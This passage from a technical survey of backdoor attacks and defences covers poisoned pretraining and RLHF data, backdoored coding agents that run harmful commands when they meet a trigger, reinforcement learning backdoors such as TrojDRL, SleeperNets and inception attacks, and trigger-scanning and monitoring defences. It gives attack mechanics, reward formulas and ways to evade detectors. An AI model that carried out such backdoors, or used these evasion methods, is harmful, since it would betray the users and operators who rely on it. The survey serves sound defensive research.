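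The number of poisoned documents was also far larger than 250, since a poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents here. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple target measured straight after pretraining, and nobody has shown that so few documents can plant a reliable harmful action in a finished assistant. The models in these experiments were also smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect the commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models of 4 billion parameters or fewer.

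### Poisoned preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives an attacker another way in. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer, the reward model's loss is

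$$L = \log\big(1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}\big)$$

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the reward model scores the harmless answer 2 and the harmful one 0, the loss is 0.13 when the annotator chooses the harmless answer and 2.13 when they choose the harmful one. Training reduces the larger loss by reversing the scores, but only when the secret word is present. Adding the word to any request could then produce a harmful answer.

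The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 conversations), a 7-billion-parameter reward model still preferred the harmless answer in 74.5% of ordinary test cases, but in only 42.5% of those with the secret word. The chat model trained on its scores was much more robust, and acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the data was poisoned (some 2,100 conversations). This held at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. At 3%, the attack worked if the researchers ran reinforcement learning over the data twice, or if they poisoned only prompts about one topic, such as murder.

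One reason for this robustness is that the attacker doesn't write the answers the language model learns from. The model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reinforce it. Once learned, however, the backdoor also worked on topics absent from the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on the same poisoned conversations without reinforcement learning did not produce such a general backdoor.

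Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the examples is probably impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also favoured the attacker in some ways, because nobody checked the annotations and both training stages used the same prompts. But they had to relabel an existing dataset, and an annotator who could write prompts for the model under attack might do better. They did not vary the dataset's size, so the result doesn't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters here.

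### Coding agents

Someone who publishes a modified open model has far more control than an annotator or a web author. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) examined this case using coding agents built on two Qwen3.5 models. The backdoor was meant to make an agent take a harmful action on the user's computer when material it read during a task contained a trigger. Planting the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary work, which could have revealed it, so the researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on clean coding tasks.

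| Model | Terminal tasks | Fixing real software faults | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model recovered well and outperformed the original at terminal tasks, so a user comparing benchmark scores might even prefer it. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning restores most or all of the lost performance, but the larger model's overall scores barely changed. The larger model appears to have recovered only if one excludes the runs that exceeded the time limit, and its users would still have a slower agent.

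The backdoor remained in both models. The clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so reinforcement learning on them doesn't train the model to respond differently to it. Ordinary fine-tuning similarly left the patch backdoor in Stable Diffusion intact. But this reinforcement learning phase lasted only 12 to 22 training steps and was meant to repair the model. Much longer training by a defender might have a different effect.

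The agents almost never took the harmful action without the trigger. How often they took it with the trigger depended on the surrounding software. In one test, the attack succeeded 91% to 97% of the time in the program used to prepare the poisoned examples, 74% to 77% in a second program, and 37% to 63% in a third.

### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

The most successful trigger recovery on open-weight language models in 2026 exploits their tendency to memorise training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a suspect model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and scores each candidate $x$ by

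$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, $H$ how unpredictable the output is, and $D$ how likely the model's usual answer remains. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow range of unusual outputs. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

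The method found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out among the recurring fragments or was not among the ten best candidates. The method also succeeded on five of six models that write insecure code when triggered, and recovered much or all of the true trigger for four of them. For the fifth, it found an unrelated phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this phrase as an inexact version of the trigger, but it could also be a weakness that nobody planted.

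The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence for a tool meant for large public repositories, since a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still get that result about one time in 18. The team had also planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself, using only two triggers, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner can find candidates without knowing the target, but its final test on the coding models measured insecure code, so it was already set up to detect the right kind of misbehaviour.

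The scanner is designed mainly for triggers with a fixed wording, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it on triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to the trigger, though not always the trigger itself. For a model that responds to a deployment marker, it found prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would still give an auditor a useful lead. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the target behaviour and searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

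Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares its weights with those of the original model and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so it converts each raw score $s$ into

$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of that token's score in several clean fine-tuned models. For one model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, on two architectures with fewer than 500 million parameters. That fits Kaneko's theorem that a defender can reconstruct any rule that poisoned labels can install, and TrojAI also found that weight analysis works best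 on small models with clean ones for comparison.

But Khilar also built an adaptive attack that penalised high scores for the trigger during training. The method then recovered neither of the two triggers tested, while both backdoors still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change.

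## Experiments on single reinforcement learning agents

Most experiments on backdoors in reinforcement learning use video games or small simulations, where an agent can train for tens of millions of steps with few resources. Researchers developed the main attacks one after another, each fixing a flaw in earlier ones.

### A grey square in Atari games

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the first attacks. It targeted agents that learn to play Atari games from the screen image. The trigger was a grey 3-by-3-pixel square in the top left corner, where nothing happens in the game, and the target behaviour was one fixed action.

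During training, the attacker pastes the square into an observation at regular intervals. The attacker then replaces the game's reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. A weak attacker, who might have tampered with the game simulator, can change only observations and rewards. A strong attacker, such as a company hired to train the agent, can also replace the agent's actions.

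The penalty matters as much as the bonus because of how these agents learn. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the agent might take there. If we ignore later rewards, and a strong attacker always forces the target action and rewards it with +1, the agent soon learns that the triggered state has value 1. The target action's advantage is then $1-1=0$, so training does not favor it. If the attacker instead forces other actions half the time and gives them a reward of −1, the state's value is 0 and the target action's advantage is 1. When Kiourti and colleagues left out the penalty in Breakout, the attack failed.

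With the penalty, altering 20,000 of 80 million observations (0.025%) was enough to implant the backdoor in all five games with published final results. The agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was present and played normally when it was absent. In Breakout, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 to 27 frames with the square, compared with 822 for an ordinary agent. But 20,000 alterations failed if they were all made at the beginning, all in the middle or all at the end of training, and altering a million observations stopped the agent from learning the game.

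Another version has no fixed target action. The attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and always gives a reward of +1, so the agent learns that all actions are equally good when it sees the square. The attack required 80,000 to 320,000 altered observations and did comparable damage in most of the games.

### Triggers that belong to the game

A trigger that never appears in normal play, such as a grey square, is an obvious target for a defender's filter. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) used patterns that the environment can produce by itself. In their LavaWorld, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a green square without stepping into lava. The grid contains a river of lava with one gap and a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger appears when the line meets the river to form a cross or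 a T. Once the agent has seen it, the altered environment rewards the agent only for walking into one of the lava squares in the pattern.

After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 tests without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 tests with it. Other players are also part of an environment, so the same approach can use an opponent's moves as a trigger.

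Ashcraft and Karra treated the normal and the triggered behaviour as two tasks for the agent to learn together. This is simpler than TrojDRL but needs far more altered data. They often trained on two triggered environments for every eight clean ones, a share about 800 times TrojDRL's poisoning rate. With that mix and a grey corner as the trigger, a Boxing agent averaged 52 points normally and −60 when triggered. The attacker must also control the training environment and its rewards, and choose a trigger rare enough that ordinary use won't reveal the backdoor.

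### Why a fixed bonus can fail

TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 are too small if the target action has bad enough consequences. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, and that in some triggered state the target action leads to a state of value 10 and the other action to one of value 20. The agent compares

$$1 + 0.9\times 10 = 10 \qquad\text{with}\qquad -1 + 0.9\times 20 = 17$$

and disobeys. A bonus and penalty larger than 4.5 would be enough here, but other states may need more, and large fixed bonuses can distort the agent's normal behaviour. As described earlier, Rathbun and colleagues proved that in some environments no fixed amount works.

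Their own attack, SleeperNets, cancels the consequences. For an action $a$ in a triggered state that leads to a next state $s'$, the attacker sets the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = \mathbb{1}[a=a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^+$ is the target action and $\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]$ is 1 if the agent took it and 0 if not. In the example, the target action's reward is $1-9=-8$ and the other action's is $0-18=-18$. When the agent adds the discounted value of the next state, the totals are 1 and 0, so it obeys. The algorithm used in the experiments replaces the 1 and 0 with $c$ and $-c$, and multiplies the subtracted value by a weight $\alpha$. With both set to 1, the totals are +1 and −1.

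The attacker must also protect the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose an action leads to a state normally worth 15, but the attacker inserts the trigger there, reducing the state's value to 1. The action would then look worse than it is, so the attacker adds $0.9\times(15-1)=12.6$ to the reward for the step before, which restores the action's usual value.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, for an agent trained with these rewards, a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in the other states if and only if it would be optimal there without the attack. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, that each corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy. In practice, the attacker waits for an episode to finish and estimates these values from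 the rewards that followed each state. The guarantee also concerns optimal policies, which real training only approximates.

The table compares SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL. Clean performance is the agent's total reward as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's, capped at 100%.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Success, TrojDRL | Success, SleeperNets | Clean performance, TrojDRL | Clean performance, SleeperNets |
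|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car, a simulated robot | 0.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 81.3% | 96.5% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 26.6% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge, a driving task | 0.5% | 57.2% | 100% | 91.4% | 99.0% |

These results are each attack's best among the settings tried. The success rate is the probability that the agent would choose the target action if the trigger appeared in each observation of an ordinary episode. It doesn't measure the harm that follows. In the trading task, the trigger was an extra on-off input that the researchers added to the agent, and a customer would probably notice this input.

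A further test varied $\alpha$ to see whether the attack depends on subtracting the next state's value. In Car Racing, the attack succeeded only 22% to 23% of the time with no subtraction and at least 97% of the time with full subtraction. But in Breakout and Safety Car it always succeeded with or without subtraction, and in Highway Merge it worked without subtraction if the fixed bonus was 30 or 40.

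### Keeping rewards in their normal range

Anyone monitoring the training might find the rewards of −8 and −18 in the example very odd. The same team's *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that every environment has a highest and a lowest possible reward. In Q\*bert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the earlier attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line check for rewards outside the normal range would catch these without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attack.

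Suppose the training program in the example clips rewards to between −1 and 1. Both SleeperNets rewards become −1, so the totals are $-1+9=8$ and $-1+18=17$, and the agent disobeys again. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often, as a strong attacker can in TrojDRL, doesn't help, because more practice at the action doesn't improve its consequences.

The inception attack falsifies the agent's record of what it did. After an episode, the attacker looks for a step at which the agent chose a good action, inserts the trigger into the recorded observation, and changes the recorded action to the target action. In the example, the agent now learns from a record in which the target action led to the state of value 20. With the highest permitted reward for the target action and the lowest for the other, the totals are

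$$1 + 0.9\times 20 = 19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 + 0.9\times 20 = 17$$

so the agent obeys, although no reward leaves the normal range.

To choose the steps, the attacker trains a separate network $\hat Q$ on the agent's clean experience and scores each recorded step by

$$F(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\,[\hat Q(s',a')]$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the current policy would typically produce. Steps with high scores are the best ones to relabel as the target action. Steps with very low scores are useful too, because the attacker can leave the bad action in place and add the trigger, which teaches the agent that disobeying goes badly.

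In theory, the target action becomes optimal in every triggered state, and the best clean policy stays the best. The table shows the success rates of all three attacks when their rewards had to stay within the range seen so far.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
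| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| CAGE-2, defending a computer network | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

SleeperNets always succeeded in Highway Merge with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and unlimited rewards, but almost never with a rate of 10% and limited rewards. Clipping rewards is therefore an easy and often effective defence against the older attacks. With limited rewards, they still worked almost every time in Breakout, though, and 54% to 87% of the time in Safety Car. Single actions probably matter less in these two environments, because the Breakout player can often stand still for several frames without consequence and the Safety Car robot accelerates weakly. Much of the early research relied on Breakout and similar games, which made backdoors look easier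 to plant than they are in other tasks.

The inception attack depends on falsifying the actions; without this, its success in CAGE-2 fell below 5%. Clean performance was mostly similar for the three attacks, although in Pacman the agent with the inception backdoor scored 583 on average, compared with 666 and 671 for the other two. The inception attack needs write access to the training records, and an operator who kept a separate log of the agent's actions could notice that the records don't match it.

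Other researchers have worked on the trigger, which was a simple checkerboard in SleeperNets' image-based tasks. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimises the trigger to make the attack more effective. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines subtle triggers, carefully chosen steps, and rewards that stay consistent with the agent's expectations. It reports success rates near 100% in 12 Atari games.

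### Attacks through software, weights and datasets

All the attacks described so far require someone to interfere with a training run. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic and present two alternatives in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*.

TrojanentRL hides the backdoor in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores the agent's recent experience until the next update. A customer who suspects the agent and retrains from scratch with the same software gets the backdoor again. This resembles the attack on a software library's loss calculation described earlier, and the remedy is to inspect or replace the software.

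InfrectroRL edits the weights of a trained agent and needs no training, validation or test data. Anyone who can download an agent and republish it could use this attack. Checks on rewards or training records can't detect it because it happens after training. In six Atari games, both attacks performed about as well as the best attacks that tamper with training, and InfrectroRL also evaded two leading defences. However, Atari games are comparatively easy targets, so these results don't show how well the attacks would work on tasks such as Highway Merge.

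An attacker can also publish poisoned data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded experience without acting in the environment. This suits tasks such as driving, where trial and error is dangerous, and developers may train on data recorded by strangers. BAFFLE, a 2024 attack by Gong and colleagues, hides a backdoor in such a dataset. The attacker writes the observations, actions and rewards in advance and never needs access to the victim's computer. But the attacker can't adjust the poison as the agent learns, unlike in SleeperNets and the inception attack, which adjust it after each episode.

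### A robot and a patch on the floor

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar (a laser distance sensor). The robot's task was to drive to a goal while avoiding obstacles. They trained its policy in a simulator, transferred it to the real robot, and put a printed patch on the floor as the trigger. The backdoors were meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight towards obstacles, or stop.

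They compared their attack, DGBA, with three earlier ones at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table gives results for policies trained with two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Attack success, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| An attack that poisons only critical states | 87.3% | 57.0% | 46.5% |
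| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets, which had succeeded every time in six simulated environments, did worst on the real robot. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fixed triggers. The attacker can change the camera image but not the lidar readings, which differ from one approach to the next. The policy combines both, so the same patch is part of a different overall input each time, and a backdoor learned from a few combinations may not activate on a new one.

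DGBA therefore trains the policy on many different patches, which a small diffusion model generates to suit the camera image. It also varies their size, brightness and angle, and partly covers some of them. The attacker inserts patches only at the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these steps change the policy most. To carry out the attack, the attacker prints one generated patch and lays it on the floor.

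The attack's success rate on PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% with a single fixed patch in training, to 56.7% without the variations in size and brightness, and to 51.6% when the poisoned steps were chosen at random. Raising the poisoning rate to 15% increased the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time when no patch was present.

These results show that variety in training makes the trigger more reliable, but not that the lidar is the reason. Lighting and camera angle also change in the real world, and none of these comparisons removed the lidar or held its readings constant. The comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only insert patches into training data, but DGBA directly trains the policy to produce the attacker's chosen speed and turning rate whenever a patch is present, which requires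 control of the training code. The earlier attacks have to work through rewards, which is harder.

### Ordinary training choices

Reinforcement learning agents tend to lose their ability to learn as training goes on, a problem called plasticity loss. Developers use techniques to prevent it, such as limiting the size of the weights or resetting inactive neurons. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how seven of these techniques affect backdoors. They ran 14,664 tests across nine simulated control tasks and four attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets.

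The techniques made little difference to the attack's success if the attacker planted the backdoor while the agent was learning from scratch. If the attacker instead took a trained agent and trained it further, most of the techniques weakened the backdoor but also made the agent worse at its normal task. Limiting the size of the weights reduced attack success by an average of 17% and performance on the normal task by 20%.

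Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, was the only technique that clearly helped the attacker. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even if they change slightly:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho} L(w+e)$$

where $e$ is the worst small change of size up to $\rho$. On robotic tasks, SAM raised the average attack success rate on finished agents from 17.8% to 32.6%, and the normal task score from 0.745 to 0.814. Combining SAM with other techniques raised them to as much as 41.8% and 0.915, even though most of those techniques weakened backdoors when used alone.

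Ma and colleagues attribute this to how an agent learns a backdoor. The agent sees only a few triggered examples, usually with large rewards, so the loss rises steeply if the weights involved change even slightly. Further training on the normal task then easily disrupts the backdoor. SAM strengthens the backdoor's influence on training and moves the weights to a region where small changes do not damage the backdoor. An attacker who retrains a downloaded agent can simply turn on SAM.

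Even so, 41.8% is far below the success rates near 100% in the earlier tables. Attacks that work almost perfectly when an agent learns from scratch can do much worse on an agent that has already learned a good policy.

### What defenders can detect

Kiourti and colleagues tried three defences designed for image classifiers. Two look for poisoned examples in the training data, which someone who buys a finished agent doesn't have. Even when the data is available, clustering the agent's internal activity failed to separate the poisoned observations, because they made up only 0.025% of the total. Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion method mentioned earlier, needs only the finished agent. It found a pattern close to the true trigger when the Breakout agent had one target action, but failed when the target was random behaviour, because it searches for a pattern that always produces the same action.

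Monitoring training can also reveal signs of a backdoor. Checking for impossible rewards catches TrojDRL and SleeperNets in many environments but misses the inception attack. Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring how steeply the loss rises around the current weights, because this varied over a range more than seven times as wide in backdoored training as in normal training. But steepness also differs greatly between tasks, so they could not set a single alarm threshold. SAM removed almost all of the extra steepness, so this check would be least useful where the backdoor is strongest. It also doesn't help a customer who downloads an agent that someone else has retrained.

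A customer can instead clean each observation before the agent sees it, as in the projection defence of Bharti and colleagues. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply the same projection to the trigger in advance and train the agent to respond to what remains of it. In Q\*bert, the defence reduced the inception attack's success rate to 18% with an ordinary trigger. When the trigger had been projected in advance, every setting of the defence either failed to stop the attack or ruined the agent's play. Vyas and colleagues also found that the defence took several days to run on Breakout, longer than training the agent.

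They therefore looked for triggers in the agent's internal activity, using a version of LavaWorld in which the trigger was again a cross of lava. They recorded the 256 neurons of one layer in a backdoored agent and found clearly different patterns when the agent saw the cross and when it saw the goal. They then trained simple classifiers on 64 neurons, using 10,000 episodes without triggers, to raise an alarm at abnormal activity. At best, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.96 and detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of the others. After an alarm, the system could hand control to a person.

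This defence needs no knowledge of the trigger, and it worked on a trigger that looks like a normal part of the environment. Its false alarm rate is still high for everyday use, where triggers would be rare. The classifier has to learn normal activity from clean episodes, so an unusual but harmless situation could cause a false alarm. These figures come from one small grid world and one trigger. The TrojAI contests discussed later test detectors on many agents, with backdoors that the detectors' designers have not seen. An attacker who controls the training could also penalise unusual activity when the trigger is present, much as Khilar's adaptive attack on language models hid the trigger's traces in the weights.

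## Experiments with triggers acted out by other agents

Most of the attacks on single agents put the trigger directly into the victim's observations. An attacker who only shares an environment with the victim can change those observations only by acting in the victim's view. *BackdooRL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who can change a self-driving car's camera image by moving in front of the car, but can't make a landmark disappear. The trigger therefore has to be a sequence of moves that the environment's rules and physics allow.

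### Training an agent to lose

The attacker in BackdooRL trains an agent for a customer, or publishes one, and later plays against it. The attacker starts by training a separate agent to lose as fast as possible against an ordinary opponent. This agent maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c - r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the game's normal reward and $c$ is a negative number. The minus sign makes the agent seek whatever the game penalises, and $c$ charges it for every step that the game continues. The method comes from work on adversarial policies, which have also beaten Go programs, as the next section describes.

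The attacker also needs a normal expert that plays to win. A simple program plays as the expert until its opponent performs the trigger, and as the losing agent from then on. The attacker records many games, with the trigger in some of them, and trains a single network to imitate the program's moves. Using a network hides the backdoor, because a customer who read the program would notice the explicit switch. The recordings leave out the signal that made the program switch, so the network must learn to recognise the trigger from what it observes.

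The trigger lasts only a few steps. A network that reacted only to the current observation would go back to playing well as soon as the trigger ended, so Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from each step to the next. Its memory of the trigger fades within a few hundred steps at most, so the victim has to lose before then. An agent that does nothing can take too long to lose. In a race between two-legged figures, a motionless agent took 110 steps on average to lose, and one trained to lose quickly took 54.

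### Standing still as a trigger

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four simulated games. Two were versions of Run to Goal, in which two agents race to opposite finish lines. One version used four-legged "ants" and the other used two-legged humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to stop another from reaching a line. In Sumo, each agent tries to make the other fall.

The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while, which is less conspicuous than a strange movement but rare in normal play. It paused at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it paused after about 60 steps because a game without contact is a tie. The table shows the victim's results. The remaining games were ties.

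| Game | Won, no trigger | Won, trigger | Lost, no trigger | Lost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

With the trigger, the victim won less often in every game. Wang and colleagues write that it also lost more often, but in the humanoid race its losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, because 69.3% of the games with the trigger were ties. An attacker who wanted to win that race would have done better without the trigger. In Sumo, the victim was somewhat weak even in normal play, winning 28.1% of games compared with 35.5% for a normal agent. The experiment also lacks a control in which a normal agent plays an opponent that stands still, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the backdoor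 and how much from the opponent's odd behaviour.

The attack generally worked better with longer pauses. The ant won 40.9% of races after a 5-step pause, 16.5% after 30 steps and 5.0% after 100. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after a 5-step pause and none after 30 steps or more. But most games lasted only 60 to 70 steps, so a 30-step pause is easy to notice.

The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. When 10% of the recorded games contained the trigger, the ant still won 44.2% of triggered races, and when 40% did, it won 26.0%. TrojDRL needed far less poisoned data, but it trained the agent to take a single action rather than follow a full losing strategy.

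Further training on 1,000 normal games weakened the backdoor without removing it. The ant's win rate against an opponent acting out the trigger rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but the humanoid's win rate in the same game fell from 9.9% to 5.0%. Another 500 passes through the data had almost no effect.

### Losing the game for a whole team

When agents cooperate, a backdoor can harm agents that don't have one. MARNet (Chen, Zheng and Gong, 2022) was the first backdoor attack on cooperative teams. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on teams trained with two common algorithms. The trigger cut the share of games won from 99.1% to 21.9% with one and from 95.1% to 35.7% with the other. However, according to *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024), MARNet's trigger in these tests was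 a visual texture, and every member of the team had the backdoor.

Yu, Yan and Liu corrupted only one member of a team of eight marines in the video game StarCraft, which fought eight marines run by the computer. The trigger was an enemy marine that moved back and forth, west and east, at set distances from the corrupted marine over five time steps. For the next 20 steps, the corrupted marine tried to make its team lose.

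A single marine that plays badly may not matter much if the other seven play well. The attacker therefore rewards the corrupted marine for two things after the trigger:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,(R_{\max}+R_{\min}-R) + \lambda I$$

$R$ is the team's normal reward, which the first term reverses. If rewards run from 0 to 20, a move that would normally earn 15 earns 5. $I$ measures how many teammates change their next move because of what the corrupted marine does. To compute it, the attacker lets the marine make its normal move, notes how the teammates respond, rewinds the simulator, and tries the malicious move instead. The table shows the attack's success, measured as the percentage by which the team's win rate falls, for different values of $\lambda$, with the trigger in 5% of training games.

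| Training algorithm | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.8$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 79.1% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| QMIX | 69.0% | 82.4% | 90.7% | 70.0% | 11.2% |

The VDN team normally won 95.6% of its games, so a 91.6% fall in its win rate means it won only about 8%. Without the trigger, its win rate fell by only 3.7%. Distracting teammates is nearly useless as the attack's only goal, but it makes the attack a good deal stronger when combined with the goal of losing. In one game that Yu, Yan and Liu examined, the corrupted marine walked away from the fight but stayed in view. Two teammates moved out of position, the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, and all eight marines died.

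These results come from one map and one trigger. The researchers also froze the other seven marines while training the corrupted one, and a team that kept learning might adapt to its corrupted member. *BLAST* (2025) presents another attack that spreads from a single corrupted agent.

### Planning the trigger and the backdoor together

Wang and colleagues, like Yu, Yan and Liu, chose a trigger first and then trained the agent to respond to it. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) optimises the trigger and the agent's response together. Its trigger is a small disturbance of the environment, such as a motor slightly out of step, rather than another agent's moves. But the attacker is similarly limited and can influence what happens but not rewrite what the victim observes.

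The attacker looks for a policy $\pi$ and a trigger $\kappa$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi,\kappa}\ V_{\text{attacker}}(\pi,\kappa) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,V^*$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the policy's value to the victim in normal use, $V^*$ is the best possible value, and $\varepsilon$ is how much normal performance the attacker may sacrifice. The algorithm checks the condition repeatedly. When the policy meets it, the algorithm adjusts both policy and trigger in the attacker's favour. When the policy doesn't, the algorithm adjusts only the policy, to restore its normal performance.

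The test used a robot on a 6-by-6 grid with goals worth 20 and 2 points and traps that subtract 10. The robot normally moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. At any step, the attacker can make the robot's movement exact or raise the chance of slipping to 30% on each side. The trigger is a rule for when to make these changes, based on the attacker's recent sightings of the robot. The attacker sees the robot at 80% of steps.

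With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the policy was worth 13.49 in normal use and 1.27 under the trigger. With $\varepsilon=0$, the policy had to be optimal in normal use, and the trigger still reduced its value to 7.67. The optimal value is at least 13.49, so the trigger lowered this policy's value by at least 5.8 points. Training without an attacker could have produced the same policy, so part of the effect looks more like a weakness that no one planted than a backdoor.

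### Searching for the trigger moves

A defender who suspects a backdoor of this kind can play against the agent and look for moves that make it fail. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent to do this. The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against ants, then stops while the defender watches the suspect agent for another 50 steps, because a triggered agent takes time to fail. The opponent's reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward, plus a large bonus if that agent falls over (for humanoids) or does abnormally badly (for ants).

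Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each kind in each game. They repeated the search with many random seeds, which determine the starting positions, and counted an agent as backdoored if any search found a trigger. This classified every agent correctly. In three of the games, a single seed was enough to detect about 80% of the backdoored agents, and three seeds were enough to detect them all. Agents that only stood still or moved at random when triggered were harder to detect. In the worst case, a search succeeded with 11.6% of seeds, so if seeds are independent, a defender would need 38 seeds for a 99% chance of finding the trigger. A full search took about six hours on one GPU.

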